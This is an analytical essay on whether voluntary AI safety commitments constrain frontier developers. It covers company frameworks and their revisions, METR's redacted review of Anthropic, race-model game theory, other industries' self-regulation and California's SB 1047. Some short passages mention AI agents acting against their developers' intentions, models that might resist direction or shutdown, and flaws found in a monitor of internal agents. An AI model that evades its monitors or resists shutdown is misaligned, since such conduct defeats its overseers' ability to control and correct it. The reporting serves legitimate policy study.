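In August 2025, researchers from Brown, Harvard and Stanford published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees had access. The team then looked for evidence in what each of the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

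The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already matched the commitments more closely. If they are right, some of the high scores reflect what those companies would have done without any pledge.

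Companies did worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Cohere, and none satisfied all three indicators. This gap is worrying because a developer cannot shut down stolen copies of a model.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company left its weights unprotected. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish proof of what they did, and a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. Some signatories barely develop models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but point out that at least one company had published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without risking their security.

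The method can also overstate a company's performance. Signatories averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, largely because those without audio or image models passed automatically. Meta earned the child-protection point by working with two child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation. Every indicator has the same weight, so supporting AI training for students counts as much as catching a spy in the security team.

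The study therefore measures how much a company can show, which is only loosely related to how safe its models are. That is still useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a promise, because the public can't tell a company that secretly protects its weights from one that does nothing. The journalist Melissa Heikkilä had found something similar earlier, in 2024, when she asked the first seven signatories directly what they had done. Six replied, and their answers showed more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on sharing information and rewarding outside reports of flaws.

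Wang and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to a design flaw. The companies made public promises to the White House, but nobody set up a way to monitor them or report the results to the public. The researchers recommend writing commitments that specify what would count as proof, fitting them to each company's role, and having companies report on progress, perhaps after six months. These changes would not add a penalty for breaking a promise, but they would make a broken promise easier to spot and a deception case easier to prove, since the company's public claim would be specific.

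### Seoul and the safety frameworks

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom, 16 companies made more specific promises by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable unless the company reduced it, and would explain the company's safeguards. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised not to develop or deploy the model. The signatories included China's Zhipu AI and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, two companies that a US state could not easily have regulated by statute.

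The Seoul commitments were much closer to a substitute for a mandate because they covered cases where a company has a dangerous model and a reason to sell it. But each company would choose its own thresholds, run its own tests and decide whether its safeguards were good enough. The commitments encouraged transparency and called for companies to explain what role outsiders would play, but did not require an independent audit.

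Anthropic published its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the biosafety levels used by laboratories that handle pathogens. If tests suggested that a model could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the policy required stronger protection against theft and better filters against misuse. In May 2025, Anthropic applied these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that danger.

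The episode is good evidence that a voluntary framework can change what a company does, since no law required the extra protection. It is weaker evidence that a framework can keep a finished model off the market. Anthropic had the safeguards ready at launch, so following the policy took money and effort but did not require the company to hold back its model while a rival sold a better one.

Other developers also published safety policies. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, keeps a list that includes policies from Amazon, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI as well as Anthropic. METR's *Updates* dates the list to February 2025.

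### How the companies revised their promises

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally allowed the company to release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was high or lower. A rewrite in April 2025 replaced this scale with two capability thresholds. A model that reaches "high" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "critical" also needs them during development. OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a category of severe risk under the framework. It reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

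Google DeepMind gave itself more discretion from the start. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would either pause further release or development or adopt additional protocols. The February 2025 version presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would protect society much less if only one developer adopted them. In September 2025, however, the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended the framework to models that might interfere with people's attempts to direct or shut them down.

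Anthropic had made the strongest promise, and its retreat drew the most attention. Its original policy committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its models advanced faster than its safety procedures. By October 2024, the policy included an exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. On February 24, 2026, the company dropped the pause commitment. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to tie itself "to the mast".

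Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the third major version, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans. It provides for a safety roadmap and risk reports, with procedures for redacting the reports and selecting outside reviewers. The policy relies on disclosure for much of what the pause commitment was supposed to achieve. One advantage of disclosure is that outsiders can see whether a report appears and criticize its reasoning, whereas nobody could test in advance whether Anthropic would have paused. However, a company can still keep training a dangerous model after publishing an excellent report on it.

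Anthropic gave two main reasons for the change, competition and politics. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others moved ahead, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the world could become less safe. According to Firstpost, Anthropic said that governments had come to favor competitiveness and growth, while discussions of safety had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". Anthropic had also hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but it had not.

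The argument about competition is partly reasonable. If Anthropic had stopped and everyone else had continued, the public might have faced the same dangers from less careful companies. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023, and its estimate of whether they would follow changed later.

Some critics are harsher. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. Mowshowitz also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. "Worthless" goes too far, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, as GovAI noted, and the protections for Claude Opus 4 were real. The critics have a stronger case about the pause, because the rewrite is hard to reconcile with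 a similar promise for the extreme case in the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic also signed. No one had the authority to hold Anthropic to either promise.

Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no single company could slow AI development without some action by regulators.

Still, companies sometimes slow down without being forced to. By September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted against their developers' intentions, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that they had slowed some training to improve safety. Cotra (2026) says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the slowdown affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. This is better evidence for voluntary restraint than any wording in a policy. But outsiders had to rely on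 the companies' own reports, and each company could decide when to speed up again.

### METR's review of Anthropic

No independent body checked whether companies kept the 2023 commitments, and by 2026 Anthropic was trying to arrange such checks for itself and other developers. That September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and said Anthropic would do so whether or not others followed. That month the company also signed a new White House accord whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive the access Amodei had proposed. Anthropic said some safety information could help malicious users or was commercially sensitive, so evaluators would examine it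 privately and publish their conclusions.

METR was already conducting one such review, an investigation from August 12 to October 29, 2026, into whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors could reach dangerous capabilities before its safeguards, or any government, were ready. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing data.

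METR had unusually deep access, including test scores for models unknown to the public, internal training measurements, and forecasts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that this exceeded METR's expectations, even though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves, so its findings are based on records and interviews.

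Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The clearest public evidence is a score combining many benchmarks, which Anthropic adapted from an index designed by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, that score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

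The estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4. METR said a true value near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may not apply well to messier work.

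Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot examine most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to a note at the top, Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed this evidence. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could state its main conclusions and disclose where the redactions mattered. Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

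That reason is plausible, and it is even a safety reason if one worries about a race between developers. In a post that Brinsa cites, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But a company can keep a trade secret from competitors while showing it to a government official who is legally bound to keep it confidential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation and urged Congress to subpoena the full report. With a subpoena, lawmakers would not need Anthropic's permission to read what METR read.

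### The August risk report

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic estimated that the speed-up from AI was substantial but less than double. According to Brinsa, the private version was less confident. Anthropic's central estimate there was a factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it said the overall effect could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

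The difference matters because Anthropic's policy uses a doubling in the pace of progress as a warning line. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in effect since July 2026 says the company crosses the line when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works for METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought after reading the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the line. METR was more cautious in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the line, but agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low.

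The public statement matched the company's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the uncertainty at the one point on the scale where it could change the answer. Nobody outside Anthropic would have known this without METR. On November 10, five days after METR published its reviews, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

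This was the second time METR had found fault with Anthropic's reasoning on the subject. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR agreed with that conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and judged that the report itself had not shown it to be true. Anthropic had relied partly on a small internal survey about the use of its model, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". Readers of the report could not have caught this error, but METR's outside review did, although it had no legal force. METR expected the company to revise the public version.

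### Whether METR is an adequate check

Seven weeks before the November reviews, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. As evidence of the closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to withdraw from an audit. METR has also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

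METR's later conduct answers part of this criticism. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would not have published the calculation of 1.97 or told readers how much of the evidence was missing. More money can ease the staffing problem, and METR said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. But METR has acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions. It took that risk this time, though a less principled or less well-funded evaluator might not.

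Cotra's September essay raises a more basic problem. Companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A legally required audit of the same question would face the same problem, so mandates have no automatic advantage here. Auditors can already check simpler things, such as whether a company reported its own figures accurately or whether its monitoring works. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, an employee of METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production systems, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR had not verified the fixes.

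Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that those supervisors have a regulator's power behind them. Anthropic, unlike a bank under examination, was able to cancel part of its METR assessment. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion.

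## When voluntary rules hold: a race model and four other industries

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause partly because its competitors were moving ahead. Game theory can help explain when a safety promise holds under that kind of competition. In other industries, the effects of voluntary rules have ranged from real improvement to none that researchers could detect.

### A race between safe and unsafe developers

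*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race to be the first company to dominate a market with AI. Each developer either follows safety precautions, which cost money and take time, or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize, and developers who finish together share it. But a developer that skips the precautions may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.

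*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler version. Two developers race for a prize B of 10,000 over W rounds (100 in the main example). In each round they also divide a small market benefit b, worth 4, in proportion to their speeds. A safe developer pays a cost c of 1 per round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer pays nothing and moves at speed s, but has a probability p of disaster.

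Suppose Tarn AI, the invented company from earlier, has one rival. Suppose also that skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and that p is 0.6. An unsafe developer then finishes in about 67 rounds, so if it wins alone and avoids disaster, the prize is worth sB/W, or 150, per round.

| Tarn | Rival | Tarn's average payoff per round | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | 51 |
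| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | 61 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p) × (sB/(2W) + b/2) | 30.8 |

The two companies face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 51 if both race safely and 30.8 if both skip safety, so both prefer a safe race. But Tarn gets more by skipping safety whatever its rival does. Against a safe rival it gets 61 instead of 51, and against an unsafe rival it gets 30.8 instead of 0.6. The rival faces the same choice, so both skip safety and get 30.8.

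The 100 developers in the model learn by imitation. A developer compares its payoff with another's, and the further behind it is, the more likely it is to copy the other's strategy. Occasionally it tries a strategy at random. In a large population, safety tends to spread if its two payoffs in the table add up to more than the two payoffs for skipping it. Here the sums are 51.6 for safety and 91.8 for skipping it, so unsafe development takes over.

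The prize is so much larger than the other amounts that two short formulas approximate the general result. A race in which everyone is safe gives developers a higher payoff than one in which everyone is unsafe if p is above 1 − 1/s. Safety spreads through the population only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast (s = 1.5), the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, developers do better as a group by taking the risk, and they take it. Above 0.78, the danger to themselves leads them to act safely. Between the two is what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, where all the developers would be better off if everyone were safe, but safety does not spread.

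Trust matters more in some parts of the dilemma zone than in others. At a risk of 0.7, a developer that skips safety while its rival stays safe earns about 46, less than the 51 it would get by staying safe too. It skips safety only if it fears its rival will. At risks of about 0.67 and above, good information about the rival might therefore be enough to keep both companies safe. Below that level, Tarn gains by skipping safety even if it trusts its rival completely.

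### Promises with and without penalties

The 2021 paper adds a step before the race in which two developers can agree to be safe. The agreement stands only if both accept. If breaking it carries no penalty, the payoffs in the table stay the same, so a rival that agrees and then cheats still earns 61 and leaves Tarn with 0.6. The agreement may even help the cheater, because some developers in the model are safe only with a partner who has agreed to be safe.

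The penalty in the model slows the cheater down, as losing some computing power or having a release delayed might in practice. The stronger version cuts the cheater's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so a safe developer moving at speed 1 wins. A penalty half that size only slows the cheater to the safe developer's speed and works less well in the dilemma zone.

Either an outside institution or the betrayed developer can impose the penalty. A developer that punishes its rival also slows itself. If its speed falls to 0.7, it still beats a cheater moving at 0.5. But if punishing reduces its speed by a full unit, it stops, and some cheaters survive in the population.

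Any developer in the model may refuse the agreement and skip safety without a penalty. In the main version, however, developers who are willing to commit also skip safety when their rival won't join. A company that refuses therefore earns 30.8, rather than the 61 it would earn if its rival stayed safe. Two committed companies earn 51 each, minus any cost of making the agreement. Anthropic's October 2024 policy included a similar exception in case competitors were less careful.

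With effective penalties, this arrangement did well at every level of risk. Openly unsafe developers dominated when the danger was low. Developers who made agreements and punished cheaters dominated through the lower part of the dilemma zone, and above that most developers were safe without any agreement. Han and colleagues also tried penalizing every unsafe developer, including those that had promised nothing. This discouraged risk-taking at low levels of danger, where it is beneficial in the model, a result they call over-regulation.

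Only the decision to join is voluntary in this scheme. Once two companies have agreed, a company that cheats faces the penalty even if it no longer supports the agreement. Han and colleagues therefore write that such commitments "go beyond the classic view of soft law", and they describe the sanctions as essential. Their scheme is more like a contract with a penalty clause than like the 2023 White House commitments, which had no penalties. They expect that an international institution would probably have to run it, since the companies in an AI race may be in different countries.

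### What the model leaves out

A disaster in the main model harms only the developer that took the risk. At a risk of 0.3, two unsafe developers earn 53.9 each per round and two safe ones earn 51, so a race in which each company has a 30% chance of disaster ranks as better for the group, which consists entirely of AI companies. If a disaster could also kill members of the public, even a modest allowance for their losses would reverse the ranking. The 2019 paper reported similar results for a short race in which the competitors shared the damage, but its model also left out harm to anyone outside the race. The warning about over-regulation therefore has little bearing on catastrophic risks. Including harm to the public strengthens the case for enforcement, because safety would then be better for everyone at risks well below 0.33.

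The model is also too hopeful about high risks because it assumes only two developers. With more developers, the upper threshold rises until even great danger no longer makes all of them act safely, because one reckless competitor can win the race. But when the prize is far off and everyday revenue matters more, safe developers tend to do well without penalties, and the chance of detection matters more than speed. Frontier companies already earn large revenues while they compete, so it isn't clear which version fits them.

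*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of this kind of research, objects that existing models mostly assume a winner-takes-all race. Companies may also cooperate, for example by building shared safety benchmarks or testing AI models together. This is a fair criticism of any claim that racing is inevitable, but it doesn't explain why a company would keep cooperating when a rival is about to overtake it.

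People seem to respond to rivals roughly as the model assumes. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a race between pairs of participants in which a safe move gained one step and an unsafe move gained 1.5. Each unsafe move also raised the player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had expected safer play when the maximum was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups.

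A further analysis of 338 participants found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and that being ahead tended to make them more careful. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and executives may behave differently from participants in a game. If companies do behave similarly, each one's restraint depends on what it believes about the others, and an outside auditor could help make those beliefs more accurate.

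*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) fixes one of the earlier model's flaws by assuming that a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of them all. Three companies choose how much computing power to spend on making models more capable. A company that speeds up improves its chance of leading the market, but takes account of only a third of the danger it adds. In the main scenario, the companies race through the critical period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared limit on research would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 6%.

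A voluntary pledge to respect that limit would not hold in Gan's model, because each company would gain by speeding up again. If one company slowed down alone, its rivals would slow only part of the way. The timing and the 75% figure come from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of the real danger, so the difference between a pledge and a common rule is more informative than the percentages. Like the earlier model, this one leaves out losses to people outside the companies.

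A binding rule can also require the wrong thing. In Gan's model, requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% reduced the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%, partly because the companies raced faster. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, a low mandatory safety standard could lead the first company to invest less in safety than it would with no regulation, while better-chosen standards could improve safety and leave both companies better off.

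### Four industries

Real companies have more choices than the developers in the model, and governments have tried to influence them in several ways. Two of the four cases below began with the federal government. The other two, the US chemical industry's Responsible Care program and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), began with industries that had suffered a serious accident. Nuclear plant owners set up INPO to inspect one another.

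| Voluntary rules | Who set the standard | Who checked | What followed a breach | Who could order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | NIST | Inspectors general, for federal agencies | Possible budget cuts for agencies | Nobody under the framework |
| Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights | The Obama administration | No designated body | No new penalty, since the draft law failed | Nobody |
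| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The trade association, though companies chose their own targets | The companies themselves | Gentle pressure from other members | Nobody under the program |
| INPO | INPO, with help from the industry | INPO inspectors and staff from other plants | Industry pressure and higher insurance costs | The federal nuclear regulator |

NIST's cybersecurity framework became compulsory for federal agencies with little difficulty because the government used officials and procedures it already had. As Liu explains, each agency had a chief information officer in charge of security and an inspector general who audited that security every year. In 2016 the budget office and the Department of Homeland Security reorganized the audit questions around the framework's five main functions, so agencies had spent a year answering those questions before the president's 2017 order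 required them to use the framework. Procurement rules then extended the framework to government contractors, and other companies adopted it as their default.

Liu treats this as proof that soft law can become binding. It is good evidence that agencies and contractors adopted the framework, but not that their computers became more secure. The framework became binding where the government was the employer or the customer, but it remains voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure as a whole.

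The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights covered companies outside that reach, so its seven rights needed a statute. A 2015 draft bill would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce them. Industry said the bill would block innovation. Consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws, an objection that has returned in the debate over AI. After three years of voluntary principles, the two sides were no closer to agreeing on what a law should contain.

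Responsible Care looks more like the safety frameworks of AI companies. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 by making Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution and emergency planning. Companies had to keep reducing waste, but each decided by how much. They also assessed their own progress every year. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

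In 2000, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether membership led companies to pollute less. They used the reports on toxic chemical releases that factories must send the Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, since a pound of phosgene, which has been used as a chemical weapon, does far more harm than a pound of methanol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the level predicted from its size and type of production.

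Companies with unusually high emissions were more likely to join the program, and members then improved more slowly than nonmembers. A second analysis, which allowed for fixed differences between companies, found no significant effect in either direction, so King and Lenox were cautious about saying that membership made companies worse. They concluded that some companies had enjoyed the program's good reputation without making the effort.

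The evidence has some gaps. Total toxic emissions fell by nearly half during the period, and nonmembers improved faster after the program began, perhaps because it drew critics' attention to them. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used data up to 2001 and a method that accounts for the fact that companies chose whether to join. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite both that study and King and Lenox's as evidence that voluntary pollution programs can be counterproductive, but also cite researchers who found such programs effective. The chemical association made outside certification mandatory from 2005.

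Nuclear power is the most encouraging example. The plants' owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, because they realized trouble at one plant would affect them all. Slides by Ellis, a former head of INPO, describe confidential reports, numerical grades and pressure from other companies. Slides published by CSIS add that this pressure can lead to executives being replaced or a plant being shut down, and that a poor rating affects the plant's insurance.

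INPO worked beside a regulator with much stronger powers. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, found that INPO had no legal authority over the plants' owners, who had not created it to replace the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The commission licenses reactors and, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, is required by law to check that each operator follows federal rules. King and Lenox cite the scholar Joseph Rees, who called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the commission ordered a shutdown.

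Devanney, a critic of the commission, credits financial incentives instead. The Price-Anderson Act, a federal liability law, in effect made the plants insure one another, so each had a reason to want experienced operators inspecting the others. No statute created INPO, but a plant could hardly get insurance without joining. Devanney may be right that INPO's inspectors knew better than the government's where to look. But even on this account, the pressure came from a statute that made each company pay for the others' accidents.

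Like nuclear power, frontier AI has the advantage of involving only a few companies, which can watch one another closely. But the two industries differ greatly in how much companies compete. Government regulation limited competition between electric utilities, so a utility had little to lose by helping another improve. AI developers compete for the same customers, and Anthropic removed details from METR's report to keep rivals from learning how to go faster.

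A commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered recommending a body like INPO for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010).

### How voluntary standards gain force

King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, finds that effective programs rely on pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. Similar pressures could make it harder for AI companies to break their promises, though some of these pressures are much better developed than others.

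Federal agencies could start now to buy AI only from developers that follow a named safety framework and open their records to an auditor. Liu points out that the federal government is already a major buyer of AI, and that its contracts bring prestige that helps a company win other customers. Liu presents this use of purchasing as a step policymakers have yet to take. Its effect would be limited because a developer can turn down a contract and keep selling to everyone else, whereas a nuclear plant cannot operate without its license.

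Safe harbors and insurance are weaker. The Texas safe harbor offers little to a careful frontier developer. An insurer could require safety tests before covering a developer, but AI companies have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson system. A developer therefore does not have to help pay for a competitor's disaster, so it has less reason to inspect that competitor's work.

Negligence law already applies to AI companies. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* summarizes an argument by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that courts could hold developers liable for careless work, such as letting a model create a destructive computer worm. To decide whether a company took reasonable care, a court often considers what similar companies do. If most frontier developers test for biological dangers before release, a company that skips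 the tests may have trouble defending itself, even if it never promised to run them.

Common practice can also protect a careless company. King and Lenox noted that a chemical manufacturer could point to its membership in Responsible Care to argue that it had not been negligent. If an industry's usual practice is lax, a company can follow it with little effort and still use it as a defense. AI companies also affect the legal standard when they revise their policies. Now that Anthropic has withdrawn its pause commitment, an injured person would find it harder to persuade a court that responsible developers pause. And courts award damages only after the harm, which could be far larger than any company can pay for.

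The threat of regulation can lead companies to regulate themselves before governments act. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes industries that do this to avoid costly government intervention. Wildeford likewise argues that companies take their commitments seriously when they expect backsliding to bring public anger and new laws, but only if governments and the public are paying attention.

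For frontier AI, this threat is uneven. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, but Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory federal licensing. Anthropic cited the political climate when it dropped its pause commitment. If companies stop expecting Congress to act, the threat will no longer lead them to do anything expensive.

### Soft law as a stage toward binding law

Liu and Wildeford both value voluntary rules mainly as preparation for binding ones. Wildeford describes a common sequence in which individual companies write policies, governments organize joint commitments, some practices become standard across the industry, and lawmakers require them if too few companies follow them. Airlines adopted safety practices through industry associations before federal regulators built on them. By the time lawmakers act, they have some evidence about which rules are workable. Wildeford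 contrasts this sequence with the National Environmental Policy Act, a US law whose reviews have delayed even clean energy projects for years.

Wildeford doubts that there will be enough time for this process with AI. Aviation had decades to develop its standards. A dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, killed 78 people in 1911 and led to the state's first dam safety law, but an AI disaster might affect billions, so lawmakers should not wait for one to learn what rules are needed. Wildeford therefore expects governments may have to impose stronger rules earlier than usual, and accepts that some of those rules will be badly designed.

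SB 53 gives some support to the idea of regulating in stages, since it made an existing practice of the major companies a legal duty two years after Anthropic published its first safety framework. But no law had made Anthropic's promise to pause binding by the time the company withdrew it. Waiting for industry practice to mature works well when companies keep up the practice while lawmakers deliberate, but if a promise is burdensome and companies are tempted to drop it, lawmakers have to act before they do, as California's legislature tried to do in 2024.

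## SB 1047, the binding law California vetoed in 2024

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, seven months after the first companies made their commitments to the White House. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) argued that the large laboratories had already agreed to test their models, and that a law would hold them to that agreement when their leaders changed or competition grew. The legislature passed the bill in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

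### What the final bill required

The final text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, if that took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The bill's duties concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a crime if a human did it. The definition covered other harms of similar gravity, but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

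SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the developer's tests, the conditions for a shutdown, and how the protocol could be changed, in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could have demanded the full one.

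Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let someone else repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it internally for anything except training, evaluation or complying with the law.

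The release ban made SB 1047 stronger than a transparency mandate. Tarn AI, the invented company from earlier, could have written a lax protocol, followed it fully and still broken the law. But the ban did not restrict training, so the bill would not have replaced Anthropic's promise to pause training.

From 2026, the bill would also have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The attorney general could have read the unredacted report, whereas no official had a similar right to see the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's review. A state agency would have had until January 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors, so the first year's audits might have varied widely in quality.

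SB 1047 would have required developers to report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Examples included the theft of a model's weights and autonomous behavior that no user had requested. The bill would also have protected employees who reported a dangerous model to the attorney general or the labor commissioner, even if the company had broken no law. This protection would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks.

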